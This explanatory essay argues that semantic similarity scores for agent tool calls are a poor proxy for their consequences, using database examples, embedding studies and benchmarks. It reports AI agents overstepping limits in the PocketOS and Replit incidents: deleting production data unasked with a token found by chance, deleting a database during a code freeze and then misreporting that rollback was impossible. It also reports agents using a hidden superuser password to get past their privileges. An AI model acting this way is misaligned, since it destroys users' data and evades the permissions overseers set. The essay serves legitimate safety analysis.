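# Why semantic similarity between actions is a poor proxy for similarity of consequences

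## What an agent's action is and what its consequences depend on

Semantic similarity is a measure of how close two pieces of text are in meaning. Software usually computes it by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, which is fast and takes little computing power. Programs built around AI systems now use these scores to make decisions. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports their use in components that decide whether a rewritten instruction still counts as the same instruction, or whether a stored answer will do for a new question. When the texts describe actions, it can be a serious mistake to infer that an action is probably harmless because it scores as similar to a harmless one. Two database commands may differ by a single word, yet one does no harm and the other destroys a company's records. Two identically worded commands can also have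 consequences that differ this much.

### Agents, tool calls and states

Most current AI agents are language models with software around them that lets them act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, "with little to no human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the surrounding software and the tools it supplies, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface.

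The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model. The release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which models reach outside systems, gives an example in which the tool is named "search" and its one argument, "q", has the value "otters". An agent that works with a database might have a tool for running commands in SQL, the standard database language. The argument is then an SQL command, so the call can do whatever that command can do.

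The effect of an agent's call depends on the state, which is everything about the environment that can change that effect, whether or not the agent can see it. A database's state includes the rows in its tables, whether anyone keeps a backup, which programs are writing to which table, and what automatic rules fire when a record changes.

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) define the terms a little more narrowly for their test of agents inside a company's IT management software. An action is a tool name with its parameters, and the state is the complete contents of the database, which is far too large for an agent to observe in full. The software also contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are small programs that run when certain records change. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. Because the employee now holds more than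 three items, a workflow lowers his security clearance by one level. A second workflow then removes any equipment that exceeds his new clearance. The agent receives only a success message.

### The transition function

A short equation holds all of this:

s' = T(s, a)

Here s is the state before the call, a is the call, and s' is the state afterwards. The transition function T describes how the environment works, including any workflows that the call sets off. The consequence of the call is the difference between what happens after it, immediately and later, and what would have happened without it. For example, if a script rebuilds a table every night, deleting that table in the afternoon leaves it missing for only a few hours.

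The equation is simplified to give one definite next state, which is good enough for deleting a table. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn to act by trial and error, notes that models of an environment typically use a stochastic transition function, which assigns probabilities to several possible next states. Both kinds of transition can occur in the same environment. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) analyses τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. It treats the transition as deterministic when the agent changes the database and random when the agent writes to the customer, because a language model generates the customer's reply.

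T takes a state and an action as inputs, and the text of a call supplies only the action. Anyone who judges a call by its text has to assume the state, usually without noticing, as when they take a table with "test" in its name to be a test table. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives an example from industry, in which an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface. The machine has a light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching in. If the beam is clear and the other safety conditions hold, the command is fine. If something interrupts the beam, the system should refuse the same command.

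### Four database calls

Four invented calls illustrate the point. Suppose a shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a database system, and an agent has access to two tables, orders_test and orders_prod ("prod" means production, the live system). Suppose also that the agent's account owns both tables and that nothing else in the database depends on them. The tables must have no dependents because, according to the PostgreSQL manual page for *DROP TABLE*, the command by default returns an error when other objects, such as views, depend on the table. Under these assumptions, all four calls succeed.

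| Call | Text | State it meets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `DROP TABLE orders_test` | orders_test is a scratch copy of 200 rows that a script rebuilds every night | Nothing that the script does not restore |
| B | `DROP TABLE orders_prod` | orders_prod holds two million live rows and has no backup | Two million rows, permanently |
| C | `DROP TABLE orders_test` | The application has been storing live orders in orders_test, without a backup | Those live orders, permanently |
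| D | `DELETE FROM orders_prod` | The same as for B | The same two million rows, permanently |

Each letter stands for a command and the state it runs in, so A and C can be different calls even though their text is the same.

DROP TABLE commands A and B could both run in the same database on the same afternoon, with the database in the same state. Their texts differ by one word, the table name. Both commands do the same thing, removing the named table along with its indexes, triggers and constraints. Their consequences differ only because the two names refer to different tables.

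A and C, by contrast, use the same command in different states. The state might have changed because a developer pointed the application at orders_test during a trial, switched off the nightly rebuild and forgot about both. A and C are a matched pair, meaning two cases that are alike in everything except the one factor under test, which here is the state. Reading the command more carefully therefore can't distinguish them.

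B and D run against the same state and destroy the same rows, but D uses a different verb and doesn't mention a table. Their effects differ slightly. PostgreSQL's *DELETE*, used without a condition saying which rows to remove, removes all of them and leaves a valid, empty table, whereas B removes the table itself. The application's next query would therefore return no rows after D and fail with an error after B. This difference would matter to a programmer repairing the system, but much less to the shop, which has lost two million orders either way.

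### Scoring the resemblance

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text. A model computes it, after training meant to give related texts similar lists. Programs commonly compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, define as the cosine of the angle between them. For two embeddings u and v the formula is

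cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of both lists, treated as vectors, means that only their directions affect the result. The result is at most 1, and people read higher values as closer meaning.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more (the production system that Frias audited used 256), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives the text of A the embedding (3, 4), the text of B (4, 3) and the text of D (5, 0), each of length 5. For A and B, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 = 25 gives a cosine of 0.96. The cosine is 20/25 = 0.80 for B and D, and 15/25 = 0.60 for A and D. C has the same text as A, so it has the same embedding, and their cosine is exactly 1. By this measure, B is more similar to the harmless A than to D, which does the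 same damage as B. These embeddings are made up, but Frias reports a similar cosine, 0.9608, between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold".

A similarity gate allows or blocks something depending on whether a similarity score reaches a fixed threshold. For instance, a gate might store the text of A as an approved example and allow any call that scores at least 0.90 against it. It would allow B, which scores 0.96, and C, which scores 1.00. Both would be false approvals, meaning harmful calls that the gate allows. It would correctly block D, which scores 0.60.

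The call `DELETE FROM orders_test` is harmless while that table is still the scratch copy. If its embedding is (4.8, 1.4), it scores 0.80 against A and the gate blocks it, which is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but leaves both false approvals. Raising it to 0.97 stops B but not C, which gets through at any threshold that lets A through.

Because the errors change with the threshold, researchers often want a measure that does not depend on one. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If harmless calls are the positive cases, the example has two positives (A at 1.00 and the extra call at 0.80) and three negatives (B at 0.96, C at 1.00 and D at 0.60), giving six pairs. The harmless call scores higher in three pairs, ties in one (A and C), and scores lower in two. The AUROC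 is therefore 3.5 out of 6, or about 0.58. Guessing would give 0.5, a perfect ranking would give 1, and an almost completely reversed ranking would give a value near 0.

### What it means to be a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they care about but cannot easily measure. Income, for instance, often serves as a proxy for socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) uses the social science term "construct" for something of interest that nobody can observe directly, and describes a measurement model as the link between the construct and observable data. This link rests on assumptions that may be wrong.

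Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that language researchers often name a convenient geometric quantity, most commonly cosine similarity, after the concept they want to measure, without checking that it measures that concept. They focus on concepts like novelty and creativity, and point out that a large distance between two documents may reflect a real break in ideas or just a change of vocabulary.

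Similarity of wording between an agent's calls is a proxy for what matters, which is similarity of consequences. The proxy can work well in some cases. If nearly all of an agent's calls only read data, then most calls that look alike are also alike in being harmless, and a gate tested on an ordinary day's traffic could seem to work very well. But the gate is meant to catch the rare call that looks like the others and does something else, and good average performance is weak evidence that it will.

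### Resemblance, effect and permission

Whether two calls read alike, whether they do the same thing, and whether they are permitted are separate questions that are easy to confuse. We can tell whether two calls read alike from their text alone. What a call does depends on both the call and the state in which it runs. Whether it is permitted depends on a rule someone has set, which may also refer to the state.

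Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, separate an action's effect on the state from whether it complies with policy. In addition to the transition function T(s, a), they define a function P(s, a), which equals 1 if the action complies with policy in that state and 0 if it does not. In their example, assigning equipment to an employee silently changes the equipment's priority, so a later transfer that looks ordinary violates the policy. Taukoor and colleagues similarly separate working out what a command requests from deciding whether to allow it at that moment.

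Harmful calls can be permitted. If the shop has closed and its owner wants the records gone, B is the right command. Two calls with nearly the same effect can also require different permissions. In PostgreSQL, only the table's owner, the schema's owner or a superuser can drop a table, but anyone with the DELETE privilege can empty it. An account with only that privilege would get an error from B but could still delete every row with D. A rule that lets the agent drop any table whose name ends in "_test" permits C.

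Names are generally a poor basis for permission. In the Model Context Protocol, servers give out identifiers called handles for things like a shopping cart or an open browser session. According to the protocol's documentation, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization every time someone uses it.

Scores have the same weakness. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines a score that measures how far outside content has shaped an agent's action, which can help detect attacks. When one necessary value was moved from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, the score made the action look more like an attack in all 24 matched cases, although the authorized action hadn't changed. The score reflected where the value came from, which doesn't show whether the user had authorized the action.

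A similarity gate first infers an action's effect from its resemblance to other actions, then infers from that effect whether the action is permitted. The first inference fails with C, because its text matches an approved call but the orders are still lost. The second fails with the closed shop, where a gate that blocked B would correctly identify the command's effect but block something the owner wants done.

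## Why nearly identical calls can have very different effects

Calls A, B and C differ only in the table they name or in what that table holds. In working systems, the effect of a call also depends on how much it covers, what relies on the thing it changes, whether anyone can reverse it, whom it reaches and what has already happened. Some of these differences appear in the text of the call as a small change, such as a missing clause or an extra space, while others don't appear there at all.

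### Which object the call reaches

The surrounding settings determine what a name in a call refers to. `DROP TABLE orders_test` deletes the table of that name in whichever database the agent is connected to. If a configuration file points that connection at the live server, the same command deletes the table there.

Some calls don't name their target. In Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, the command `FLUSHDB` empties the numbered database that the connection has selected, and every connection starts in database 0. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models routine jobs on nine database systems, with production data in Valkey's database 0. Agents lost protected data in 57 of the Valkey trials. In 23 of these, the agent ran a `FLUSHDB` that it meant for staging (the copy of a system where developers try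 out changes before release) and emptied production. If the production data had been in another database, those commands would not have deleted it. The researchers chose this layout themselves and warn that it affects their figures.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists the resources it manages in a "state file". Fortune (2026) traced the trouble to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left him with duplicate resources to clean up. His agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev explains that he let it run because he believed the file listed only the new duplicates. He hadn't noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive and replaced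 the current file with an older one, which listed the production system. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. The same command would have been correct before the agent replaced the file.

The credential used for a call matters as much as the name, since a call to drop a table succeeds only from an account with the right to drop it. Kaya and colleagues hid a superuser's password in an application table and gave the agents accounts with few privileges. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make changes their own accounts could not make. That is a small share, but most agents never came across the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

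### How much the call covers

`DELETE FROM orders_prod WHERE id = 42` removes one order. Without the `WHERE` clause, the command becomes `DELETE FROM orders_prod`, which removes all of them. Every word in the second command also appears in the first, so a search for dangerous words would treat both alike.

A small change to a command can also greatly change its effect when the command contains a wildcard, which stands for any name that fits a pattern. On a Linux machine, `rm -r logs/*` deletes the contents of a folder called logs. With a space before the slash, `rm -r logs /*` deletes the folder itself and then everything else on the machine that the account has permission to delete.

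In a calendar, the choice is often between one meeting and a whole series. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that gives agents two tools, `cancel_occurrence` and `cancel_series`. In the paper's opening example, an agent cancels the single meeting that the user asked about, then cancels the series as well.

The scope of a call can also change while its text stays the same. `DELETE FROM orders_prod WHERE status = 'draft'` is a sensible way to clear out abandoned shopping baskets. If a faulty update has just marked every order as a draft, the same command deletes every order.

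### What depends on the object

In a real database, unlike in the worked example, other tables usually refer to the table being changed. Suppose each row in an orders table refers to a row in a customers table, and an agent runs `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7`. Depending on how a developer defined the link, the database may refuse the command, delete the customer and all their orders, or keep the orders and blank out their customer field. The rule is part of the orders table's definition, and the command doesn't mention that table.

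Backups are an easily overlooked dependency. Kaya and colleagues placed a full copy of the orders table beside the original, then told agents that the application used five named tables and asked them to remove anything else. The copy was not on the list. In 215 of the 392 trials in which agents permanently lost protected data, they lost only a backup copy, either in this task or in another that asked them to free disk space.

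It's debatable how to count those trials. No original order disappeared, and the user had more or less asked for the deletion. But if someone later runs call B, the shop can no longer rebuild the table from the copy. Dropping the copy does no immediate harm, but it changes what a later, identical call will do. Counting the rows missing after each call would attribute the damage only to B.

### Whether anyone can undo it

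Apache Cassandra, another database system, by default takes a snapshot before it drops a table or empties one with `TRUNCATE`. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with each system's standard settings, agents caused no permanent loss of protected data in 432 trials on Cassandra, because the snapshot undid every such loss. They caused permanent loss in 15% of trials on MySQL and 15% on SQLite. The gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary user. The researchers attempted recovery seconds after each mistake, when snapshots are most useful. They had also loaded the MySQL data with its change log switched off, so the log, which is on by default, could not be used to rebuild anything.

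The same database commands can be reversible in one system and permanent in another. In PostgreSQL, an agent can run `DROP TABLE orders_prod` inside a transaction, which is a group of commands that the database can cancel together, and then roll the transaction back to restore the table. In MySQL, dropping a table makes the change final immediately, so a rollback doesn't restore it.

Tools can be labeled in advance by what they do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts them into those that only compute, those that read, those that write something correctable, and destructive ones, whose changes can't be undone. This works well when each tool does one thing. But a tool that runs any SQL command needs the most severe label because it can drop a table, so A, B, C and D all get that label, as does every harmless query. A tool's label also can't reflect whether last night's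 backup succeeded.

### Who else the call reaches

Moving a meeting to 11 o'clock is a small change when three colleagues are going. If the event also includes people from a partner company, the calendar may send all of them a new invitation. An email to the same distribution list address reaches whoever is on the list that day, and a client may have joined since the agent last used it.

Effects that reach people outside the organization are also harder to reverse. A shop can restore a deleted row without its customers ever knowing, but it cannot undo the disclosure once a customer has read a message meant for someone else.

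### What has already happened

Kaya and colleagues gave their agents a task in which they had to raise certain order totals by 10% because prices had gone up for Turkish customers. Running an update that multiplies each total by 1.1 does this correctly, but running it twice multiplies each total by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so customers owe 21% more. An agent may well repeat a call like this if the first one changes the data but the confirmation gets lost.

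A call is idempotent if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. Setting a total to 1,100 is idempotent, but adding 100 to it isn't. *Small agents should know what their tools do* flags whether each tool is idempotent and counts a sequence of calls as unsafe if it repeats a non-idempotent write.

The flag is useful for immediate retries. It is less useful when the call is repeated the next day, because other programs may have changed the data in between. Emptying orders_test twice in a row has the same effect as emptying it once. But if the application has started storing live orders there since the first call, as in C, the second call destroys them.

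### The PocketOS deletion

Several of these differences were present in an April 2026 incident in which an AI agent deleted production data at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent in the code editor Cursor, where it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. Crane described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April, the day after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything.

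According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests from one program to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes.

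The agent then sent one request to Railway, whose operative part was:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume and were deleted too, leaving a copy that was three months old. By Crane's account, all of this took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, his customers had no record of who was arriving to collect cars, and he spent the day helping these customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

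When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* rightly cautions against reading such a statement as insight, since a model produces an apology from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The agent wrote its explanation after the event, in reply to an angry question, and the explanation does not prove that a guess about staging caused the request. However, such a guess is consistent with the request, which contains an identifier and does not mention staging or production. A request to delete a disposable test volume would have differed only in the characters of the identifier.

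Railway confirmed the main facts within days. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agreed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also reported that Railway had recovered all the data in the database. The company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The agent's request had set off a cascading deletion that made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete and quoted Crane's 27 April post sharing the news.

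The two companies disagreed about the token. Crane complained that Railway's tokens were "effectively root", meaning any of them could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but conceded that its process for creating tokens made the widest one the easiest to get. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, put more of the responsibility on the customer's side. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes his statement to ABC News, in which he blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, and an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. By then Crane had softened his tone, and he credited Cooper with restoring the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the deletion.

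Crane said that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but that the agent had broken both Cursor's rules and his own project's. Cursor does not seem to have responded publicly that week. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

The delay that Cooper mentioned gave a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the API performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so the identical request now schedules a deletion that the customer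 can cancel.

### The Replit deletion

An earlier incident was possible because there was no boundary between development and production. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create programs by describing them. Fortune reported that he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and recovered the data.

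Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and attributed it to an agent "in development" that had reached the production database. The company then separated development from production, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers now test changes on a dedicated development database by default. A careless deletion during development would now erase some test data, even if the command were identical to the one that deleted production data. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can access production data only through a read-only copy.

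The agent could see the result of the command it had run, but its advice about the rollback was wrong because it misjudged the recovery system, which determined whether the loss was permanent. Kaya and colleagues note that in all three of the PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club cases, the instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data came back from a layer that the agent could not reach. Grigorev, for instance, got his database back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

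In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Unauthorized writes in office work

Anecdotes like these can't show how often agents make changes they shouldn't. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts such changes in a controlled setting. Its benchmark, SABench, consists of 201 invented office tasks involving innocent requests about email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program replays the agent's changes and flags any that are not on the list, apart from trivial ones such as marking an answered email as read.

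The design crosses four kinds of state with four kinds of trap. The object that the user means may be independent of its surroundings, part of a dependent structure such as a recurring series or an email thread, reachable by outsiders, or connected to records in another tool. The traps are

- an ambiguous request, such as one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she has sent two with that subject;
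- a look-alike target, such as a similar email from a different sender;
- a cascade, in which a change sets off further effects, such as new invitations to outside partners;
- an opening for overreach, such as an internal ticket about the same problem as the email that the user wants answered.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS case), attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. Among the successful runs, 12.8% contained an unauthorized write. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four models sent the reply and then also commented on a related ticket, which nobody had requested. Rates of unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

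Unauthorized writes also varied by state. Agents made them in 22.1% of runs with dependent states and 21.0% with cross-tool states, but 9.4% with independent ones. The paper describes this as an association, not a causal effect. Each group has its own tasks and requests, whereas matched pairs would place the same request in each of the four states. Differences between the requests might therefore account for part of the gap.

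In an ambiguous task, the agent should ask before it writes anything, so every run in which it writes without asking counts as an unauthorized write. The last column shows the rate for requests with a clear target, calculated by subtracting those runs from the published totals.

| State around the target | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
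| Reachable by outsiders | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Dependent | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Cross-tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

The whole difference comes from the ambiguous requests. When a request had one clear target, agents did no worse in dependent and cross-tool states than in independent ones. When the user's words fitted more than one object, agents in dependent states usually picked one and acted, although their instructions told them to ask. SABench is therefore good evidence that agents go wrong when a description could refer to several things in the environment, but weak evidence that complicated environments cause trouble in general. Even the finding about ambiguity rests on few cases, since only eight of the ambiguous tasks have a dependent state and only thirteen have a cross-tool state.

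SABench also measures whether a write was authorized, not how severe the violation was. It counts a stray comment on an internal ticket the same as an email to the wrong customer, although it separately records whether outsiders could see the write. They could in about half of the 337 runs with a violation. Whether a write was authorized can also be disputed. Three people judged 106 of the writes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but reached no clear majority on the other 28.

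*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 reported incidents with coding agents and grades the damage on a five-level scale. It places 326 of them, nearly 60%, in the two most severe levels, and finds data loss in 31.1% of all incidents. People are more likely to report a deleted database than an unwanted comment, so these shares probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

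## What text embeddings measure

Some of the differences that determine what a call does appear in its text. A similarity score can help with these only if they change the embedding enough and in a useful direction. That depends on how the encoder, the model that computes embeddings, builds its vectors and on what its developers trained it to do.

### From a sentence to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might split `DROP TABLE orders_test` into "DROP", "TABLE", "orders", "_" and "test". Each token starts with a fixed vector, which the network's layers adjust according to the surrounding tokens to produce a contextual vector. "Test" gets a different contextual vector after "orders_" than after "driving".

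To compare whole texts, the encoder has to reduce each text's token vectors to a single vector, a step called pooling. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, describe two common methods. One averages the token vectors, and the other takes the vector of a special marker that the encoder adds to every sentence.

Averaging token vectors dilutes small edits. If a sentence has 40 tokens and an edit changes the vector of only one, the average moves by a fortieth of that change. In practice the other vectors also change a little, because each depends on its context. A single "not" could in principle alter all 40, but whether it does depends on how the model was trained.

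### What the training rewards

Developers usually train encoders by contrastive learning. They collect a very large number of text pairs that people or datasets treat as related, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training then pulls the two members of each pair together and pushes them away from other texts. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give a common form of the quantity that training reduces, the loss. For one text q it is

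loss = −log( e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) )

Here p⁺ is the partner of q, each p⁻ is a text that should be far from q, and sim is the cosine similarity. In the standard version, the p⁻ are the partners of other texts in the same batch. Developers often divide the similarities by a small number, the temperature, to enlarge the differences between them.

Suppose q is "How do I delete a test table?", its partner scores 0.8, and the only other text in the batch is about gardening and scores 0.1. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 0.001, so there is almost nothing left to improve. If the batch also contained instructions for deleting a production table that scored 0.8, the loss would be about 0.69, and training would push the two sets of instructions apart. Random batches rarely contain a text so similar to the partner, so shared topic and vocabulary are usually enough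 to bring the loss close to zero.

This suits a search engine much better than a safety check. Someone searching for whether a drug is safe in pregnancy needs the pages that warn against it as much as those that recommend it.

Cosine similarity can also largely miss information that the vectors contain. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) treats it as a sum with one term for each dimension of the vectors, in which dimensions that carry negation get no extra weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found this problem in a model that matches images with captions. Putting "not" before a concept shifted the text's vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The vector therefore encoded the negation, but the similarity score reflected it poorly.

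### Small edits that change the meaning

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli et al., 2026) compares a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations with two edited versions. In the original, funding for certain grants "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" hardly alters the meaning and gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. Changing it to "may not be available" reverses the meaning but gives a higher similarity, 0.98. The scores may reflect only the number of words added, which is two in the first edit and one in the second.

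Other encoders make the same mistake. Cao used nine encoders to compare a headline about polar bears with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored both at 0.95. Truong and colleagues found that MPNet, a widely used encoder, placed "Global warming is real" closer to a denial than to an emphatic agreement. The table shows one encoder for each example. For the polar bear headline, it shows the encoder with the widest gap between the two scores.

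| Original | Similar meaning | Opposite meaning | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding "may be available" | "may very well be available": 0.96 | "may not be available": 0.98 | SONAR |
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity": 0.82 | The original, negated: 0.94 | gte-base-en-v1.5 |
| "Global warming is real" | "There is no doubt that global warming is real": 0.78 | "Global warming is a hoax": 0.81 | MPNet |

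To test more than hand-picked examples, Cao also used a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, and checked whether a sentence was closer to its partner or to its own negation. For pairs rated 0.8 or above, the sentence was closer to its partner in 77% of cases, averaged over the encoders. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it was closer to its negation slightly more than half the time. Adding "not" therefore lowered the similarity score about as much as changing some details would.

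Antonyms cause similar trouble. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) expected sentences to move well apart when they replaced a word with its opposite or added a negation. This did not clearly happen in any model they tried, and they suggest the reason is the large overlap in wording. Newer encoders do better on a test that combines the two edits. An antonym plus a negation restores the original meaning, and the encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. Cao reports that two older encoders averaged 33%, the same as guessing, while eight newer ones averaged 59%. The best encoder, built on a large language model, reached 82%.

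Embedding models handle numbers even less well. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. The right answer scored higher in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Results varied with the number format. One encoder, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74% on numbers like 0.8, but the average on four-digit whole numbers was 50%. Two numbers can still get different vectors, but the difference is a poor guide to which one satisfies the condition. A check that has to tell a refund of 50 from a refund of 5,000 needs that information.

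Embeddings can also lose word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words in different roles. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral et al., 2026) found that after ordinary training, sentences with swapped roles or an added negation scored nearly as high as genuine matches. Sentences with a reversed spatial relation scored close to 1.

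### Code, commands and arguments

Agents' calls look more like code than like headlines, and the best evidence on code comes from *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026). Kapoor and Khan collected 939 small Python tasks, each with a description, a working function and up to four copies of that function with one deliberate bug, such as swapped arguments or a wrong comparison. They ran every function to confirm that the working ones passed their tests and the buggy ones failed. They then tested whether 23 embedding set-ups could find the right code for each description among all 4,694 functions.

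The best of them, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, always had the working function among its first ten results but ranked it first only 33.1% of the time. Picking at random among a task's five versions would give about 20%. When Kapoor and Khan removed the buggy copies, the same encoder ranked the working function first in 99.3% of cases, but with a single buggy copy present this fell to 67.8%. The encoder could find the right topic almost perfectly but was only modestly better than chance at telling working code from broken code. Making larger edits or putting several bugs in one function did not improve the rankings. The low scores apply only when a near-copy is present, and nobody has measured how often that happens in ordinary code search.

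Security patches also produce near-copies. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, used the encoder CodeBERT to compare vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9988. They propose high similarity as one sign that some risk remains after a patch. But they acknowledge that a good patch may change a single comparison in the code, so a successful repair should also produce a high score.

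Interpreting a cosine also requires knowing which values are typical for the encoder. *DisasterBench* (2026) compared the descriptions of 26 tools that do different jobs. With the encoder E5-small, all 325 pairs scored above 0.77. With another, MiniLM, fewer than one pair in five exceeded 0.50. Such differences between encoders are one reason fixed thresholds are hard to set.

Calls A and B differ in an identifier, the name of a table. In *CreativeBench* (2026), renaming one variable in a program moved the program's embedding by a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.0008. Adding a short comment moved it about nine times as far, and the average distance between different models' solutions to the same task was 0.0813. A small distance is right for a renamed variable, because the program still does the same thing, but the name in a `DROP TABLE` command determines what the command destroys.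 A command is also much shorter than a program, so changing a name in it probably moves its embedding further than 0.0008.

The encoders that are best at finding code by its purpose may be the least sensitive to such details. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) applied five kinds of rewriting to programs and measured how far the embeddings from 14 encoders moved. Embeddings from the encoders that were best at finding code with the same function moved less under all five. Changes to control flow, the order in which a program's steps run, moved the embeddings least. Inserting code that does nothing was among the changes that moved them most.

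Few published studies measure embeddings of commands, and none seem to measure how far changing one argument moves the embedding of a tool call. *CogTax* (2026) embeds 585 shell commands to sort them by difficulty for teaching. It first removes details specific to one instance, so that the vector captures the type of operation. That is sensible for teaching, but a similar step that removed table names would turn A and B into the same text.

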